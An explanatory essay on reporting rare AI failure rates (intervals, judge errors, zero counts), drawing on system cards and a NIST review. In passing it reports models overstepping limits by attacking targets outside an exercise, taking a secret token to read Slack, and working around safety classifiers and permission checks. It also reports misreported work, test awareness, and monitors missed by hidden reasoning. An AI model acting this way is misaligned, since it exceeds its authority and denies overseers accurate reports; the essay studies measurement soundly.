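| Unit of count | The same traffic can give 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users. |
| Period | A share of users grows with the length of the period, and rates vary from week to week. |
| Model version | Companies update models and their standing instructions without changing the product's name. |
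| Sampling frame and exclusions | A business customer needs to know if the sample left out business customers. |
| Raw count and sample size | With both numbers, anyone can calculate an interval. |
| Number of distinct users | A hundred failures from three people are weaker evidence than a hundred from a hundred people. |
| The judge and its measured errors | When a failure is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. |
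| The interval and what it covers | Most intervals cover only sampling error, which may be the smallest error. |
| Changes since the last report | A new definition or judge can move the rate when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. |

One sentence can give the count, sample size, unit and period, and a note on the same page can give the remaining details.

### One result, reported badly and well

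Suppose a company measures how often its assistant misreports its own work. All the figures in this example are invented. A bad report might read:

> In September, our assistant misreported its work in just 0.03% of chats, down 40% since spring.

A good report of the same data is longer:

> A reply misreports work if it claims an action that the tool records show did not happen. Claiming that tests passed when none ran counts, but saying that untested code "should work" does not. The sample is 400,000 replies by version 2.1, drawn at random from consumer traffic between 1 and 14 September 2026. Consumer traffic makes up 80% of all replies, and the rest comes from business customers and users who refused the use of their data. The judge flagged 120 replies. Two people checked all 120 and confirmed 84, from 72 users. The confirmed rate is 21 per 100,000 replies, with a 95% interval of 16 to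 26 that covers only sampling error, including repeated failures by the same user. The checkers found no failures in 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies, so the judge could have missed up to 30 more per 100,000. If the 20% of traffic outside the sample fails between half and three times as often, the confirmed rate for all traffic is between 19 and 29 per 100,000. The spring report gave 50 flags per 100,000, but it used an older judge. The new judge flags 33 per 100,000 in the same spring sample and 30 per 100,000 in September, a difference that chance could explain.

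The 0.03% in the bad report is the share of replies, not chats, that the judge flagged, and 30% of those flags were false alarms. Most of the 40% fall came from the change of judge. With the same judge and two samples of 400,000 replies, the number of flags fell from 132 to 120, a difference of 12 with a standard error of at least 16.

The interval takes one line of arithmetic. Of the 72 users, 66 had one confirmed failure and six had three. The standard error of the count is approximately the square root of the sum of the squared counts per user:

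√(66 × 1² + 6 × 3²) = √120 ≈ 11

The 95% interval for the count is therefore 84 ± 1.96 × 11, or about 62 to 106 failures in 400,000 replies. Dividing by four gives 16 to 26 per 100,000.

The range that accounts for missing traffic uses the bounds explained earlier. The low end is 0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 10.5 = 19 per 100,000, and the high end is 0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 63 = 29.

### Why the ranges should stay separate

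Merging these ranges by taking the worst case for every error at once gives 14 to 79 per 100,000. This range is useful if the company labels it as a combination of extremes. Calling it a 95% interval would be wrong, because "half to three times as often" is an assumption about people nobody sampled, and nobody knows how likely it is to be right.

Merging also hides what would reduce the uncertainty. A sample ten times as large would narrow the combined range only to about 17 to 74, because most of the range's width comes from failures that the judge may have missed. Checking 40,000 unflagged replies instead of 10,000 would lower the top of the range from 79 to about 47 if it again found no failures. Readers who disagree with the assumption about missing traffic can replace it only if the company reports it separately.

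### Zero cases, near-ties and numbers of people

A report of no failures should give the number of records examined, the upper limit from the rule of three, and evidence that the search would have recognised a failure. For example, it could read "No cases in 20,000 runs, so at most 15 per 100,000 if the judge misses none". Reporting only "0.0%" is not enough, because rounding to one decimal place turns any rate below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, into zero.

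The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises to see if it would attack targets outside the exercise. According to OpenAI's system card, the model did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. If the true rate in the second case was 2 in 500, a test with only 100 runs would have found no such attacks about two times in three.

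OpenAI reports some counts of zero well. Astra never tried to attack a decoy that researchers had planted in very difficult hacking tasks, and OpenAI warns that this does not establish how the model would behave elsewhere. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, found no falsified labels in 20,000 runs of a control condition. The upper limit on the rate would be 15 per 100,000, but Apollo does not consider its low rates substantial evidence, because the model often recognised that it was in a test and the testing lasted only three days.

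Rankings should include a range of possible ranks for each item. Sorting the items into tiers is simpler but can lose information. In the WildChat ranking, calling prompts C, D and F "joint fourth" would hide that C is clearly ahead of F. Ranges of 4 to 6 for C and 5 to 7 for F preserve some of that difference.

Multiplying a rate per reply by the number of replies estimates how many failures occurred, but not how many people they affected. If the invented assistant wrote 100 million consumer replies in those two weeks, a rate of 21 per 100,000 implies 21,000 confirmed failures, or 16,000 to 26,000 with sampling error. Those 21,000 failures would have affected 21,000 people if each happened to a different person, but 7,000 if each affected person had three. A company that wants to publish the number of people affected should count those users in its own log.

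Multiplying a share of users by a user count gives a valid number of people only if both figures cover the same product and period. The 560,000 people derived earlier from OpenAI's 0.07% could be anywhere from 520,000 to 600,000 because of rounding alone, and OpenAI published no interval from which to calculate the remaining uncertainty.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish

OpenAI's October 2025 figures on users in distress are still among the few public rates that cover a whole product's users. OpenAI gave the number of replies behind each of its expert comparisons (677, 630 and 507), but only percentages for production traffic. Its June 2026 study of GPT-5.4, by Williams and colleagues, follows the list above much more closely, giving the unit, dates, exclusions, sample size and standard errors.

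Rates in the system cards of autumn 2026 often come from tests or from inside the companies. The Astra card describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, in which a monitor graded the work of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

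| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 | 34 |
| Rate per 100,000 tasks | 135 | 63 |
| 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | 106 to 169 | 43 to 88 |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

OpenAI's text gives no intervals, but readers can calculate them from the counts it includes. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70% if the flags are independent. OpenAI also describes four of Astra's flagged cases, which shows readers what severity 3 means in practice. In one, the model took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

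The card calls the prevalence of this behaviour very low. That description fits flags at severity 3 and above, but about one task in seven had a flag at severity 1 or 2. Those flags include overstated confidence and false claims of success, so the definition of the behaviour needs to appear beside the rate.

The monitor is a bigger problem because it relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than Sol's. Some of the fall in flags could therefore have occurred because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. This would explain the whole fall only if the monitor caught serious misbehaviour by Astra less than half as often as by Sol. That seems unlikely for destructive actions, which OpenAI found a monitor can often recognise without the reasoning. Measuring the monitor's error rates for each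 model on these tasks would show how much of the fall is due to missed misbehaviour.

OpenAI is better at recording changes. The Astra card opens with a dated log of six changes made in September 2026, including a correction to health scores and the removal of a chart. The company also discloses that it expanded its misalignment categories from six to 11, which could raise the number of flags even if a model's behaviour stayed the same. Readers still have to look for later documents, as OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate addenda and updates for other GPT-6 models.

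Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a rate from the company's internal use. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched other agents with permission checks disabled. The executive summary gives the rate of these cases as "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", but doesn't give the number of cases or the number of monitored completions.

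This figure is hard to interpret because it is a share of completions, and one agent session can contain many completions. If each session had 200 completions and every case came from a different session, 0.01% of completions would correspond to 2% of sessions. If the cases clustered in a few sessions, the share of sessions could be far smaller.

Anthropic also reports that its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. In the same summary, it describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. That doesn't mean the model hid anything in internal use, but readers need to know the monitor's sensitivity to interpret the finding of zero cases.

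Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model's safety classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, with blocks falling by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If those were the only two categories of blocked requests, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. But the percentages don't show how many requests either version blocked, or how many of the blocks were mistakes.

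Google's responsibility update (2026) describes post-launch monitoring and remediation as part of how the company governs AI. Such a description does not show how often the monitoring finds a failure. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page presents the cards as overviews of how the company designed and evaluated each model, which is different from reporting on its use. The percentages Google published on unmentioned shortcuts, discussed earlier, came from a training run and not from users' conversations.

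### The gaps in method that NIST recorded

Companies have no agreed format for reporting these frequencies. For the NIST document of March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They report a lack of trusted standards for monitoring deployed AI, including standards for which metrics to collect. They also quote a warning from one of the papers that this lack can lead to misleading measures of performance.

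Two of the gaps directly concern failure rates. Reliable labels for real conversations often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist, so a judge's errors are hard to measure. Participants also asked how to set a baseline and how far a result should move from it before someone acts.

One anonymous workshop participant called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". This is an opinion, not a NIST finding, and the workshops did not measure how many companies omit uncertainty intervals. The document's stated contribution is to identify problems and report experts' views, so it is a better guide to what is missing than to what a report should contain.

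Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. A team that must lower its failure rate can improve the model, but it can also narrow the definition of failure or choose a judge that flags fewer cases. Such changes are much harder to hide if the team lists every change since the last report and runs the old and new judges on the same sample.

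### What Pinterest records and what it publishes

Social media platforms have more experience with this kind of measurement. Facebook released software for classifier-assisted sampling in 2017. Dobi and colleagues describe a daily system at Pinterest that records most of the items in the list above. For every run, it stores the sampled posts and their weights, the judge's labels, and the versions of the judge, its instructions and the policy. It also alerts a staff member when a weekly change exceeds the threshold set for that policy.

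An outside auditor could use records like these to recompute any day's figure. The cost would also be manageable for an AI company. At Pinterest, labelling with a language model costs about 95% less than human review and allows daily measurement, whereas human review allowed only monthly or quarterly studies.

Pinterest is a weaker precedent for disclosure because it keeps the rates confidential. It reports its judge's accuracy only as within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, which doesn't give the false-alarm rate. Outsiders can't estimate the rates from user complaints either, because confirmed user reports correlate only weakly with prevalence at Pinterest.

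### Objections to fuller disclosure

User privacy has the clearest support of any objection in the NIST document. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing, and that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could identify its user even without a name. These are strong reasons not to publish conversations, but much weaker reasons to withhold a sample size, an interval or a judge's error rate, because none of these describes an individual. A company can write its own borderline examples instead of quoting users and combine very small categories.

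Detailed rates could also help attackers, because a table of success rates for specific jailbreaks would show them which ones to copy. Companies can instead group jailbreaks by severity, delay publication until they have fixed a weakness, or publish a broad range such as "1 to 10 per 100,000". With that range, however, readers would not see a rise from 1.1 to 9.9, while a rise from 9.9 to 10.1 would move the rate into the next range. Broad ranges therefore suit the most sensitive categories better than ordinary failures such as misreported work.

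Some journalists will turn a careful estimate into an alarming headline, and companies that fear this can't prevent it by leaving out details. OpenAI published percentages of users in October 2025, and others multiplied them by its number of users. A company that publishes its own projection, with a range and a sentence on what it doesn't cover, at least gives journalists a better number to quote.

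The most serious objection to disclosure is that it can make companies that search harder for failures look worse. Suppose two models both fail in 50 of every 100,000 replies, but one company's judge catches 90% of the failures and the other's catches 30%. If neither judge raises false alarms, the first company reports 45 failures per 100,000 replies and the second reports 15, so the first company's model appears to fail three times as often. Publishing each judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, would let readers correct for this, since 45 ÷ 0.9 and 15 ÷ 0.3 both equal 50. But the second company has little reason to measure its judge's sensitivity well, and participants in the NIST workshops described a general lack of incentives to report incidents. A disclosure requirement for every company would work better than voluntary disclosure.

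Outside auditors could partly answer every objection, because they can examine what the public shouldn't see. An auditor with access to the log could draw a new sample, check flagged and unflagged replies by hand, and publish only the rates and ranges. By checking 300 flags, the auditor could estimate the share that are correct, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Finding missed failures would take many more checks, as in the invented example.

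Auditing a failure rate would require more access than the outside tests of Astra involved. Apollo tested a near-final version of the model for three days and could see its reasoning for two of them, but an auditor would need access to records of the model's use. The auditor would also need the freedom to publish an unwelcome result, especially if the company is paying for the audit.

Registering forecasts in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, addresses the suspicion that a company chose its measure after seeing the results. A company could deposit its forecast with an outside body, along with the definitions and the judge's instructions, and keep it private until after the release. This would make it hard to drop an embarrassing category unnoticed, though it wouldn't show that the judge is accurate.

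The company could also register beforehand the rate at which it would delay a release or withdraw a model, so that readers can check whether it acted when the rate reached that level. The blogger thezvi similarly asks, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, what higher score on Anthropic's biology tests would have crossed the company's threshold.
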